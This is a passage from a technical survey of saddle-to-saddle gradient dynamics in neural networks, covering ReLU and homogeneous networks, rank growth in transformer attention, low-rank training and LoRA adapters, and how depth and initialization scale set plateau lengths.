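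Boursier and colleagues proved that training on any number of perpendicular inputs visits one intermediate saddle. At that saddle, the network fits all the examples of one sign exactly and outputs zero on the others. Training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. The proof needs at least one positive neuron that starts out active on every positive example, and at least one negative neuron that starts out active on every negative example. With ten positive examples, only about one random neuron in 2,048 meets the positive condition, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of examples. Boursier and colleagues expect narrower networks to learn functions with more kinks and to visit one saddle per kink.

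The proof assumes perpendicular inputs, which is a severe restriction because there can be no more of them than input dimensions. The assumption matters because it makes the neurons stop turning before they grow. With general inputs, the neurons may keep turning while they grow, and the phases would then no longer be cleanly separated. The proof extends only to inputs whose overlaps are about as small as the starting weights. The paper's experiments on high-dimensional data still showed an intermediate saddle.

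### Homogeneous networks near and beyond the origin

Other work gives up the full trajectory and covers more networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. A two-layer ReLU network has degree 2. Near the origin, such a network's squared loss is approximately a constant minus

N(w) = Σ y_i·f(x_i; w),

the correlation between its outputs and the targets. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved for degree 2 and arbitrary data that the weights settle in direction while they are still small. The direction is a critical point of N among weight vectors of length 1. (Some starts have no such direction, and their weights become negligible instead.) The same happens to the small weights near certain later saddles, with the remaining error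 in place of the targets.

*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) shows that a network with a small enough initialization leaves the origin along the path that begins exactly in the settled direction, and that this path leads to the next saddle. Under certain conditions, neurons that are silent in that direction stay silent until the network reaches that saddle. The proof requires gradients that vary smoothly with the weights, so it covers deep networks that raise the ReLU's output to the second power or higher, but not networks that use the ReLU itself.

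Later saddles are harder to analyze because some of the weights are no longer small. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies saddles at which some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. It proves that a network that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it long enough for the small weights to settle in direction. What happens after the escape is known only from the paper's experiments, in which gradient descent approached another saddle of the same type, and the neurons that had stayed silent near the first saddle were still silent at the second.

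Kumar and Haupt turned this into a training algorithm. It trains a network with one neuron per layer, adds a neuron with prescribed incoming and outgoing weights, and trains again. The algorithm resembles greedy low-rank learning, but it adds neurons instead of increasing the rank.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe the training of two-layer networks from small weights as alternating between two steps. First, the dormant neurons increase a utility function, which corresponds to slow alignment on the plateau. Then one of them activates, and the active neurons minimize the loss, which corresponds to the rapid drop. Kunin et al. prove that this procedure matches gradient flow in diagonal linear networks as the starting weights approach zero. As the three-input example showed, the match requires the procedure to carry over each dormant neuron's progress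 from one plateau to the next.

Their main nonlinear application is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Networks with quadratic units learn this task through Fourier features, which are waves of different frequencies. They learn these features in order, from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

### Leaving the origin in deep ReLU networks

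*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the first escape from the origin at any depth. An escape direction is a direction in weight space along which weights near the origin grow without turning. Weights grow at some speed along each escape direction, and the fastest direction is the natural candidate for the path that training takes. In deep linear networks, all layers are rank one along this path.

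A small dataset shows that ReLU networks can differ. Place eight points evenly around a circle and give them targets that alternate between 1 and −1. If all layers of a three-layer ReLU network have rank one, it can compute only what a single neuron can, and its best speed is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Four first-layer neurons that respond to the directions right, up, left and down allow the network to compute

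max(0, |x₁| − |x₂|)/4,

which is ¼ at two opposite points and zero at the other six. This direction has speed 0.5, and its first layer has rank two. When Bantzis and colleagues trained networks of several widths on a version of the problem near the origin, wider networks found the faster direction more often. Finding the fastest direction is computationally intractable in the worst case even for shallow networks, so some datasets might require an enormous width.

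The theorem concerns layers far from the input. Along the fastest direction, the share of the sum of a weight matrix's squared singular values that doesn't come from the largest one is at most a constant times 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer's position. The ReLU also has less effect the deeper the layer. The constant can be very large. For the eight-point data, if the best speed stayed at 0.5 as depth grew, the bound would fall below 1 only after about layer 115,000.

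Practical networks come much closer to rank one than the theorem guarantees. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and saw two plateaus. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, so ReLU networks may need depth as well as a small initialization to move from saddle to saddle. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later saddles have higher bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values that the network's function can pass through. The theorem covers only the first escape, and they have not proved that training finds the fastest escape direction.

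### Leaps between groups of inputs

Some targets force a network to discover several relevant inputs at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the leap of a target. Suppose there are d inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, and the target is a sum of products of a few of them. Arrange the products in the order that keeps the largest number of new inputs per step as small as possible. That number is the leap. For example,

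z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇

brings in one new input, then two, then four, so its leap is 4. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1, while its last term alone has leap 4.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step learns a target of leap k on d inputs in about d^(k−1) steps, or d steps if k = 1, apart from logarithmic factors and exceptional coefficients. With 100 inputs, the target z₁z₂z₃z₄, which has leap 4, would take around a million steps. Adding the term z₁z₂ lowers the leap to 2 and would reduce the number of steps to around a hundred, because the network learns the simpler product first, which makes the remaining inputs easier to find.

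The exponent comes from the same kind of growth as in quadratic units. For a product of k inputs, the weight w on each relevant input grows in proportion to the product of the other k − 1 weights, so roughly w′ = w^(k−1), which is v′ = v² for k = 3. Each weight starts at about 1/√d, and for k > 2 the growth takes a time of order d^((k−2)/2). Noise from single examples limits the learning rate, which is of order d^(−k/2) in the proof. Dividing the time by the learning rate gives d^(k−1) steps. The plateau is long here because each neuron initially has little overlap with the relevant inputs, and the plateau lengthens as d grows because that overlap shrinks.

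In a simulation with d = 100 inputs and 300 neurons, the target was a sum of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each including all the inputs in the one before. The network learned the products in that order, with plateaus of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, so the intermediate solutions were partial sums of the target.

The proof covers a narrower case, with normally distributed inputs and nested products that each add a leap of at least 2. Training adjusts the first layer before the second and limits the size of the weights. Even then, Abbe and colleagues obtain the right length for each plateau only if the leaps increase and the learning rate changes between them. Whether training follows the same pattern when a large leap precedes a smaller one remains an open question.

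### Networks that stay at an intermediate solution

The next point a network reaches on its path can be a local minimum instead of a saddle. A ReLU network with three examples can show this. Suppose the inputs x = −1, 0 and 1 have target outputs 3, 2 and 3, and the network has a constant second input that serves as the bias. Three neurons fit these points exactly with the function 2 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

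When we train a wide two-layer ReLU network from very small weights, any neuron with a positive outgoing weight that is active on at least one example turns towards (0, 1), because the target outputs are all positive. In that direction, it is active on all three examples. Neurons with negative outgoing weights turn away until they are active on none, after which their gradient is zero. The remaining neurons can only produce a straight line on the data. Gradient flow moves them to the best such line, the constant 8/3, and the loss drops from 3.67 to 0.11.

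It then stays at 0.11. Small changes to the active neurons only shift or tilt the line, and the silent neurons receive no gradient. The network ends at the best one-neuron fit, which it would also compute near a first saddle, even though it has enough neurons for a perfect fit.

Smaller starting weights do not help because, as in linear networks, they delay the neurons' growth but not their alignment, which gives the neurons more time to settle in direction. With larger starting weights, some neurons may still be active on only one or two examples when the loss drops, and these can later fit the bend.

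Boursier and Flammarion analyse this kind of failure in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024). In one phase of their proof, the network's function stays within a small error of a single ReLU unit. Bantzis and colleagues cite the paper for cases where a group of aligned neurons fails to split. The early alignment that makes intermediate solutions simple can therefore also stop a network from leaving them.

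### Learning in stages from an ordinary start

Networks can learn in stages without small starting weights. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, studied two-layer networks whose neurons start with weight vectors of length about 1, so the output is not negligible at the start. The inputs are d independent normal variables, and the target is a sum of r terms, σ(x₁) + … + σ(x_r), with an even function σ such as the absolute value.

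Zhou and colleagues use Hermite polynomials to split the target into uncorrelated parts by degree. The network learns the constant part first. It then learns the quadratic part, which reveals which inputs matter, and then everything of degree 4 and above, which separates the individual inputs. For r = 20 and σ(x) = |x|, their formulas give the following losses, apart from small residuals.

| Learned so far | Loss | Time of the next drop, up to logarithmic factors |
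|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 131 | 1/r |
| Constant | 3.6 | 1 |
| Constant and quadratic | 0.45 | r |
| Everything | 0 | – |

In the first stage, the average squared length of the neurons rises until the network matches the target's mean, and then it stays fixed. After that, some weights can grow only if others shrink, unlike in growth from a small initialization. Weight moves from irrelevant inputs to relevant ones, and then from neurons that mix several relevant inputs to neurons that line up with one. The resulting equations have a Lotka–Volterra form, like those of diagonal networks.

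The proof uses gradient flow with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) and a modified speed during one short interval. It requires at least d³ neurons, which is a million for d = 100, but unmodified gradient descent went through the same stages with 250 neurons.

These stages do not show that the network visits saddles. Their lengths depend on r, and there is no initialization scale α to shrink, so one cannot test whether the plateaus lengthen as α falls.

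## Rank growth in transformers

Every attention head in a transformer multiplies pairs of weight matrices, the same kind of product that creates saddles in linear networks. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved that a simplified transformer with tiny starting weights moves from saddle to saddle. Each move raises the rank of at most one attention product, and by at most one. They also measured a gradual rise in rank in ordinary transformers, where the proof does not apply. Rank can rise for other reasons, so this result is limited evidence for saddles.

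### Attention with diagonal matrices

An attention head receives a sequence of vectors, the rows of a matrix X, and computes

softmax(X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ) · X W_V W_Oᵀ.

An attention head's key and query matrices, W_K and W_Q, affect the output only through their product, which determines how the head compares vectors. Its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, also act only through their product, which determines what the head mixes.

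If all four matrices are diagonal, both products are diagonal too, with entries w_K,i·w_Q,i and w_V,i·w_O,i, and the rank of each product is its number of nonzero entries. Boix-Adserà and colleagues train only these attention weights and freeze the rest of the transformer, including its feedforward layers. The model then has the form h(x; u⊙v), where u collects the key and value weights, v collects the query and output weights, and h is generally nonlinear. For a single head on 50-dimensional vectors, u⊙v has 100 entries. Diagonal linear networks are the special case in which h is a weighted sum of the inputs.

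### One stage of the theorem

Each pair of weights obeys the equations of a diagonal linear network, du/dt = v·g and dv/dt = u·g, where g is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. As before, u² − v² stays constant and w = u + v obeys dw/dt = g·w. These two quantities determine both weights.

Near a saddle the pulls are almost constant, and each w grows or shrinks exponentially. Write w = α^b. The exponent b starts at 1 and changes at the rate −g in rescaled time. A positive pull takes b down to 0, where u and v are both of ordinary size and have the same sign. A negative pull takes b up to 2, where u + v is of order α². The product (u + v)(u − v) is still of order α², so u − v must be of order 1, which means that the two weights are of ordinary size with opposite signs. The time left until a coordinate activates is therefore

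b/g if g > 0,  (2 − b)/|g| if g < 0.

(The q of diagonal linear networks is 1 − b.)

Take three products with α = 10⁻⁶, every u starting at α and every v at 0. If the pulls at the origin are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the products would activate at rescaled times 2, 2.5 and 10. The first activates after a plateau of 2·ln(10⁶), or about 28 units of ordinary time. By then the second product's weights have reached about 0.03 and −0.03, while the third's are both near 8 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the pulls on these two change to −0.1 and 0.2 once the first has settled. The second then needs another 0.2/0.1 = 2 units of rescaled time and the third needs 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the second activates next despite its weaker pull.

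Activating a coordinate starts a jump whose duration does not depend on α. Gradient flow trains the new coordinate together with those already active until they reach a stationary point, while all other weights remain negligible. Some of the previously active coordinates may become inactive during the jump, but no coordinate besides the new one can become active. Each stage can therefore increase the rank of at most one W_K W_Qᵀ or W_V W_Oᵀ across all heads and layers, by at most one, and it can also lower some ranks. As α → 0, the weights at any rescaled time between jumps converge to the stationary point of that stage.

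### What the theorem assumes

With squared loss, a linear model's loss is convex in the products, so each refit has a well-defined answer. This isn't guaranteed in a transformer, so the theorem has to assume good behaviour along the training path. Most of these assumptions concern the stationary points that training will visit, so nobody can check them from the data alone.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
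|---|---|
| The model and the loss vary smoothly with the weights | ReLU feedforward layers (GELU, a smooth relative, is allowed) |
| One coordinate activates strictly before the others, and no coordinate that has just switched off has zero pull | Ties |
| The active weights sit at a strict local minimum of the loss restricted to them | Losses that keep falling as the weights grow |
| Small disturbances do not change where a jump ends | Paths that split during a jump |
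| Training follows gradient flow from a vanishing start | Adam, and ordinary initialization scales |
| Only diagonal attention weights train | Full matrices, trained feedforward layers |

The second condition fails in the three-input diagonal example whose solutions were (3, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (1, 9, 10). At (0, 10, 0), the first coordinate has just switched off and the pull on it is 20 − 6 − 14 = 0, which violates the condition.

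The third condition matters more in practice. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, behaves like e^(−β) for large β when a model can predict the labels with certainty. The weights then grow without bound and never reach the stationary point that the stage requires. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that regularization might fix this.

One experiment tested the theorem on a diagonal head that learned to copy another, using squared error on 1,000 random sequences of ten 50-dimensional vectors. As α fell from 0.1 to 10⁻³², the loss curves in rescaled time approached a fixed staircase, and some steps were already visible at α = 0.01. In the 10⁻³² run, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 was also added to the active weights at five random moments. The weights quickly returned to their earlier values, as they should near a strict minimum. Smaller noise at the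 start of a jump did not change its endpoint. Both the theorem's conclusion and its assumptions hold up in this toy problem.

### Measuring rank in real networks

Full weight matrices in a trained network almost never have an exact low rank, because every singular value is at least slightly above zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore use the stable rank,

‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂² = (sum of the squared singular values)/(largest squared singular value).

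It equals 1 for a rank-1 matrix and n for a matrix with n equal singular values. The three-mode linear network from earlier, with strengths 3, 1 and 0.5 and a starting product of 10⁻⁶ in each mode, gives these values:

| Time | Loss | Modes learned | Stable rank of the network's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.13 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.617 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.115 | 2 | 1.11 |
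| 20 | 0.000 | 3 | 1.14 |

The stable rank falls from 3 to 1 while the loss hardly changes, because the weights are aligning with the strongest mode. It then barely changes during the two later steps. The gap between stable rank and actual rank is even larger for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of size 1, which has a stable rank of 2 and an actual rank of 101. For this reason, *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) instead uses an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values, which is about 89 for the same matrix.

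Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained all layers of standard transformers with Adam and cross-entropy loss, using default initial weights and no weight decay or dropout. For the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a vision transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer, 512-dimensional vectors and 128-dimensional heads for 500 epochs (passes through the data). They also trained a larger vision transformer on ImageNet for 360 epochs and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for 3 epochs.

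With default starting weights, W_K W_Qᵀ starts as a large random matrix with a high stable rank. The experiments therefore tracked the change in the product from its initial value. The stable rank of this change rose gradually in all these models and stayed small compared with that of the random starting matrix. The change in W_V W_Oᵀ behaved in the same way. The rise was easier to see on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the rank of the change stayed so low that there was little growth to observe. Training the CIFAR models with stochastic gradient descent also gave a gradual rise.

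A further experiment multiplied the starting weights of the 6-layer model by different factors, except in the layer that turns image patches into vectors. With smaller factors, the change in the weights over training had a lower stable rank, and its singular values grew more visibly one after another. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics would predict a trend in this direction. But the sweep compares spectra, so it doesn't test the sharper prediction that the pauses between rank increases should lengthen in proportion to ln(1/α).

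### Rank growth without saddles

The stable rank of the weight change can also rise gradually in a model with no saddles. Suppose a linear model has a single weight matrix and two input directions with variances 1 and 0.1, and its weights start with an error of 1 in each direction. The squared loss is convex, so it has no saddles. Under gradient flow, the change in the weights has singular values 1 − e^(−t) and 1 − e^(−0.1t), and its stable rank is 1.01 at the start, 1.02 at t = 1, 1.40 at t = 10 and 1.99 at t = 50. This holds for any scale of starting weights, because measuring the change subtracts them out.

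Part of the growth also comes simply from adding up updates, since the change in the weights starts as the zero matrix. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) notes that a single step of stochastic gradient descent produces an update whose rank is at most the batch size. Adding many such updates, computed from different examples, tends to raise the rank. The low ceiling on the rank also has another possible explanation. For deep linear networks with a low-rank target, *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) presents a theorem in which the weight updates stay in one small subspace throughout training. If the target has rank r, only 2r singular values change, with or without plateaus.

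Weight decay can also lower rank. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) trained transformers on the Pile, a large text collection, and found that stronger decay lowered the rank of attention products, noticeably so at the commonly used strength of 0.1. Weight decay cannot explain the results of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who used none, but it makes it harder to infer saddles from the spectra of published models.

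With adaptive optimizers, small initial weights no longer cause long plateaus. Muon, for example, gives all the singular directions of an update roughly equal size. For a single weight, this means steps of constant size, with a direction set only by the gradient's sign. If u and v in the two-weight model both start at 0.001 and follow such steps at speed 1, a target slope of 1 is half learned at t = 0.706. Starting at 10⁻⁶ moves this only to 0.707, whereas under gradient flow the time doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. The order of learning also changes. A mode of strength 1 is complete at t = 1, before a mode of strength 3 at t = 1.73, whereas gradient flow learns the stronger mode first.

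*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds this parallel learning in Muon when each step uses all the data. Small batches add noise that makes the growth rates depend on the gradient's size again, and sequential learning returns. Adam's steps are also roughly constant in size while the gradient is steady. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent on a task in which a one-layer transformer must find the relevant position in a sequence. Adam ended the plateau up to almost a hundred times sooner on the hardest versions. The paper also cautions that training steps under Adam are not proportional to gradient-flow time. A gradual rise in rank under Adam is therefore weak evidence of whether the network stayed near a saddle.

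### What newer measurements add

The closest match to the theory comes from language models with smaller initial weights than usual. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights, drawing the initial weights with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is a layer's input dimension. For d = 2,048, the usual γ = 0.5 gives 0.022 and γ = 1 gives 0.0005. They measured the stable rank of the weight matrices without subtracting the initial weights. At γ = 1, the stable rank of the first layer's query matrix and of one of its feedforward matrices dropped steeply and then climbed, as in the three-mode table. At γ = 0.5, the stable rank started high and declined slowly, with no low-rank stage.

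Shrinking the initialization further did not help. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, and Hang and colleagues estimate that the layers' combined contribution relative to the input scales as d^(1−γ). This ratio is about 45 at γ = 0.5 and 1 at γ = 1. For larger γ, the layers contribute almost nothing at first and the final loss gets worse. This is a reason to keep the initialization of practical transformers well away from the limit α → 0, in which the theorem holds.

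Other measurements in language models show rank settling or falling. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) tracked the stable rank of every weight matrix. Query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training, while the matrices that write into the model's running representation kept gaining stable rank through the main phase of training. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of attention matrices dropped sharply early in language pretraining and then levelled off. In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026), which examined a 355-million-weight model with a modified form of attention, the effective rank of the first layer's attention fell from about 100 at step 1,000 to 4.58 at step 4,000. The share of layers with rank 5 or less grew from 50% at step 4,000 to 92% by step 23,000.

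None of this directly contradicts Boix-Adserà and colleagues, because a matrix can lose rank as its random initialization fades, even while the learned change to it gains rank. They make a similar point about an earlier report that trained transformer weights are not low-rank. Still, if the rank only falls, it is hard to describe training as moving up from one simple solution to the next.

*Focus and Dilution* provides stronger support by analysing the saddles themselves. It treats a one-layer transformer with full matrices and cross-entropy, which the diagonal theorem excludes. The data come from a random process in which the next token is never certain, so finite outputs are enough for the best predictions. After the outer matrices become rank one, the weights approach a second critical point, where the model ignores context and predicts each token at its overall frequency. There the outer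 matrices are stable, but the query and key matrices have exactly one unstable direction. The query and key matrices grow from size ε along that direction, so the attention product emerges with rank one after a time of order ln(1/ε).

An experiment with four tokens followed this order, and the loss dropped markedly as the query and key matrices became low-rank. On two text datasets, the attention weights and embedding sizes went through similar phases, but these are only indirect signs of a saddle. The model also has one layer, one head and no layer normalization. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) adds a related theorem for several heads. If the heads start within ε of a particular symmetric configuration, they come close to a fixed point in time about ln(1/ε), and the value weights move before the attention scores.

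### Training methods that start at low rank

If training needs only a few directions early on, storing all of them from the first step wastes memory and time. *InRank* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bases a training method on this idea. It writes each weight matrix as W₀ + UV, where W₀ is the usual random initialization, kept frozen, and the thin matrices U and V hold the learned change. This change starts with rank 2, along the strongest singular directions of the gradient, and U and V are widened as training proceeds.

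InRank decides when to increase the rank by training some extra buffer directions and comparing the variance of their singular values with the variance of all the singular values. Its measure is one minus the ratio of the first variance to the second, and the rank grows until the measure reaches 0.9. If the singular values are 10, 6, 1 and 0.5, a rank of 1 leaves the 6 in the buffer, and the measure falls well below this threshold. At rank 2, only 1 and 0.5 remain in the buffer, the measure exceeds 0.99, and growth stops.

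The supporting theorem covers linear networks with two weight matrices. For any starting size, each mode of the change follows the logistic curve of the two-weight model minus its starting value, provided the starting weights already align with the data's singular directions. Clear steps also require a starting value far below the target. With a target of 1 and a starting product of 0.1, a mode begins at over a third of its top speed and has no plateau.

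Zhao and colleagues applied InRank to the feedforward layers of GPT-2 and trained for 100 epochs on WikiText-103. To save time, they let the rank grow only during the first epoch, since most growth happened early. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. The fixed-rank runs used InRank's final rank from the first step.

| GPT-2 size | Full rank | InRank | Fixed rank | Average rank under InRank | Training time, full rank and InRank |
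|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 254 of 768 | 23.9 h, 19.1 h |
| Medium | 20.6 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 286 of 1,024 | 28.7 h, 18.0 h |
| Large | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 312 of 1,280 | 55.6 h, 34.6 h |

The savings are substantial, but most come from the low rank itself. Raising the rank gradually improved perplexity by only 0.1 to 0.4 over training at the same rank from the start. The full-rank models also got worse as they got bigger, which suggests overfitting on a small corpus, and a rank limit may help there by reducing capacity. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) drops the growth and pretrains at a fixed quarter of full rank, close to the 24–33% that InRank arrived at. Its scaling experiments apply this ratio to models of up to 2.7 billion weights, reducing the largest to 1.5 billion.

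Later methods raise the rank on a schedule. *ProPolar* (2026), a method for networks that store an image or other signal in their weights, increases the rank along a cosine curve and can estimate the starting rank from early gradients. *ZOMP* (2026) tunes the prompts of vision-language models without access to gradients. It uses few components until it has spent a set fraction of its query budget, then adds the rest, because each noisy estimate is easier when it covers fewer coordinates, a reason unrelated to saddles. *Dynamic Rank Adjustment in Diffusion Policies for Efficient and Flexible Training* (2025) instead reduces the trainable rank of robot-control networks during training. The success of a rank schedule is therefore poor evidence about the path that unconstrained training takes.

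*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared how weights changed between checkpoints under five low-rank pretraining methods and under ordinary training, in models with 60 to 350 million weights. GaLore and Fira, which build low rank into the optimizer rather than the weights, came closest to ordinary training. The methods with low-rank weights lacked many of the small singular values that ordinary training produces in the value and output matrices. ReLoRA, which trains a low-rank change and periodically merges it into the full weights, was furthest from ordinary training. Ordinary pretraining evidently changes the weights along many weak directions as well as the few strong ones.

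### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a large pretrained model with few trainable parameters. It freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only a change BA, where B and A are thin matrices of a chosen rank r. InRank uses the same form. Boix-Adserà and colleagues ask whether gradual rank growth might help explain why LoRA works well.

LoRA training most resembles saddle-to-saddle dynamics at the start. The gradient for B contains A as a factor and vice versa, so B = A = 0 is a critical point, where the network computes the same function as the pretrained model. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) analyses gradient flow on a matrix problem, starting near this saddle. The adapter first aligns its directions and then escapes the saddle, and smaller starting weights give better alignment. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) shows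 that training makes no progress if both factors start at exactly zero.

But a LoRA run may start at the pretrained function without starting near the saddle. For example, a one-weight pretrained model might have a slope that is 0.5 too small, and an adapter uv with u = 0 initially. If v starts at 0.001, gradient flow closes half of the gap after about 14.5 time units, mostly spent on a plateau. If v starts at 1, this takes about 0.7 time units, with no plateau. The adapter initially leaves the function unchanged in both cases, so the initial size of v determines whether the pretrained solution counts as one that training visits.

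LoRA also limits its update to rank r, however long it trains, whereas in the experiments of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, ordinary training appeared to approach low rank without any constraint. The matrix they subtract is random, while LoRA's frozen matrix already encodes most of what the model has learned, and correcting a trained model with a low-rank update requires much less than learning everything in a few directions. *Bi-Phase Training* cites earlier work for the view that a single rank-r subspace is too restrictive for pretraining from scratch.

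Whether unconstrained fine-tuning is naturally low-rank depends on how rank is measured. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) subtracted the pretrained weights from those of instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. Apart from Gemma's token embeddings, the differences had full rank or nearly so, but this measure counts even the tiniest singular values. *Behemoth* (2026) used full fine-tuning to alter a single fact in a small model, and found that fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the weight change. Fine-tuning only some of the layers lowered the number further, in some cases tenfold, with similar success at the edit. *Behemoth* concludes that the measured rank of a full fine-tuning run is a poor guide to choosing r, since changes of very different rank can achieve the same result.

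## What sets how long each solution lasts

A network leaves a solution once the next component, such as a mode or a neuron, has grown from a negligible size to an ordinary one. Near a strict saddle, small weights grow exponentially, so the network stays for a time of ln(1/c)/g, where c is the component's size when the network arrives and g is its growth rate.

In a two-layer linear network with mode strengths 3, 1 and 0.5, where all modes start at 0.001, the strongest mode takes ln(1000)/3 = 2.3 units of time to reach 1. By then the second has grown tenfold, to 0.01, and it takes another ln(100)/1 = 4.6. When the second mode reaches 1, the third is at 0.03 and takes another 6.9. The network stays at the intermediate solutions for a long time partly because the later modes are weak, and it would stay longer if those modes had not been growing from the start.

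### Depth

Suppose a model multiplies its input by N weights, all equal to w, and has to learn a slope s. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the product of the others:

dw/dt = w^(N−1)·(s − w^N).

While w is small the bracket is practically s. For N = 2 this is exponential growth, and the wait is ln(1/w₀)/s. For N of 3 or more, dividing by w^(N−1) and integrating gives

1/w₀^(N−2) − 1/w^(N−2) = (N − 2)·s·t.

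Once w reaches ordinary size, the second term on the left is negligible next to the first, so

t ≈ 1/((N − 2)·s·w₀^(N−2)).

For s = 1, the waits are as follows.

| Starting weight w₀ | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The approximation is good for small starts. With N = 3 and w₀ = 0.001, the exact time to half-learning is about 999.

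The waits differ so much because the relative growth rate is s·w^(N−2). At w = 0.001 and s = 1, this rate is 1 for two weights, 0.001 for three and a millionth for four. Deep chains also grow slowest at the start, so the first doubling of w takes half of the wait for N = 3 and three quarters for N = 4, compared with a tenth for N = 2.

Jacot and colleagues derived the same scaling for deep linear networks that start from random weights of size α. The first escape takes time of order ln(1/α) with two layers and α^(−(N−2)) with N ≥ 3 layers. They also found that no path leaves the origin faster than one on which the network acts as a single chain along the strongest singular direction, with all layers growing together. The formula above therefore gives the shortest escape time, and a random start takes longer by a constant factor.

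With an aligned start, each mode of a deep linear network evolves as a separate chain. In a three-layer network with strengths 3, 1 and 0.5 and α = 0.001, the modes arrive at times of about 333, 1,000 and 2,000. When the first mode arrives, the second has grown only from 0.001 to 0.0015, whereas in a two-layer network it would have reached 0.01. This is why deeper networks separate modes of similar strength much more easily.

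Random differences in initial size also matter more in deeper networks. Halving a mode's initial size adds 0.7/s to its learning time in a two-layer network, where s is the mode's strength, but doubles the learning time in a three-layer network. A three-layer network can therefore learn a weaker mode first. For example, a mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.002 is learned at t = 500, while a mode of strength 1.5 that starts at 0.001 is learned at t = 667.

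### Small layers in nonlinear networks

Do these laws survive a nonlinearity? Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that for the first escape they do, with one change. Their networks have any number of fully connected layers, a single output and a smooth activation that is close to linear near zero, such as tanh or GELU. The first r layers start at scale α and the remaining layers at ordinary scale. Up to constant factors, the escape time is

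- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/α)/Γ for r = 2,
- α^(−(r−2))/Γ for r of 3 or more.

Γ = ‖E[yx]‖ plays the role of s. It is the length of the vector found by multiplying each input by its target output and averaging over the data. The exponent depends only on the number of small layers, while total depth, width and activation affect only the constants. In a ten-layer network with two small layers, the wait is logarithmic. Shrinking a third layer to 0.001 raises a factor in the wait from about 7 to 1,000.

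In a chain where r weights are small and the others have product κ, each small weight w follows dw/dt ≈ κΓ·w^(r−1), so the large layers change the wait only by a constant factor. The large layers also barely move during the escape. When the small layers reach size 0.1, the large ones have changed by an amount of order 0.01.

The harder part of the proof is showing that the small layers grow in step, as they must for the chain to be a fair model. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers exactly constant. With a smooth activation h, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on z·h′(z) − h(z), where z is the input to a neuron. For tanh this is about −(2/3)z³, which is less than a millionth in magnitude at z = 0.01, so the layers stay nearly balanced until the network leaves the saddle.

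Γ is the length of a sum of vectors, so different parts of a target can cancel. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the target is the sum of two equally strong tanh features, each responding to one input direction. If the directions are perpendicular, the escape takes 1.4 times as long as when they coincide. At an angle of 150°, it takes 3.9 times as long. When they are opposite, Γ is zero and the law no longer applies, because the target has no linear correlation with the input. Rawal and DeWeese found that Γ predicted held-out escape times to within about 1%, whereas three other measures of the target, which ignored the angles, were off by 38% to 49%.

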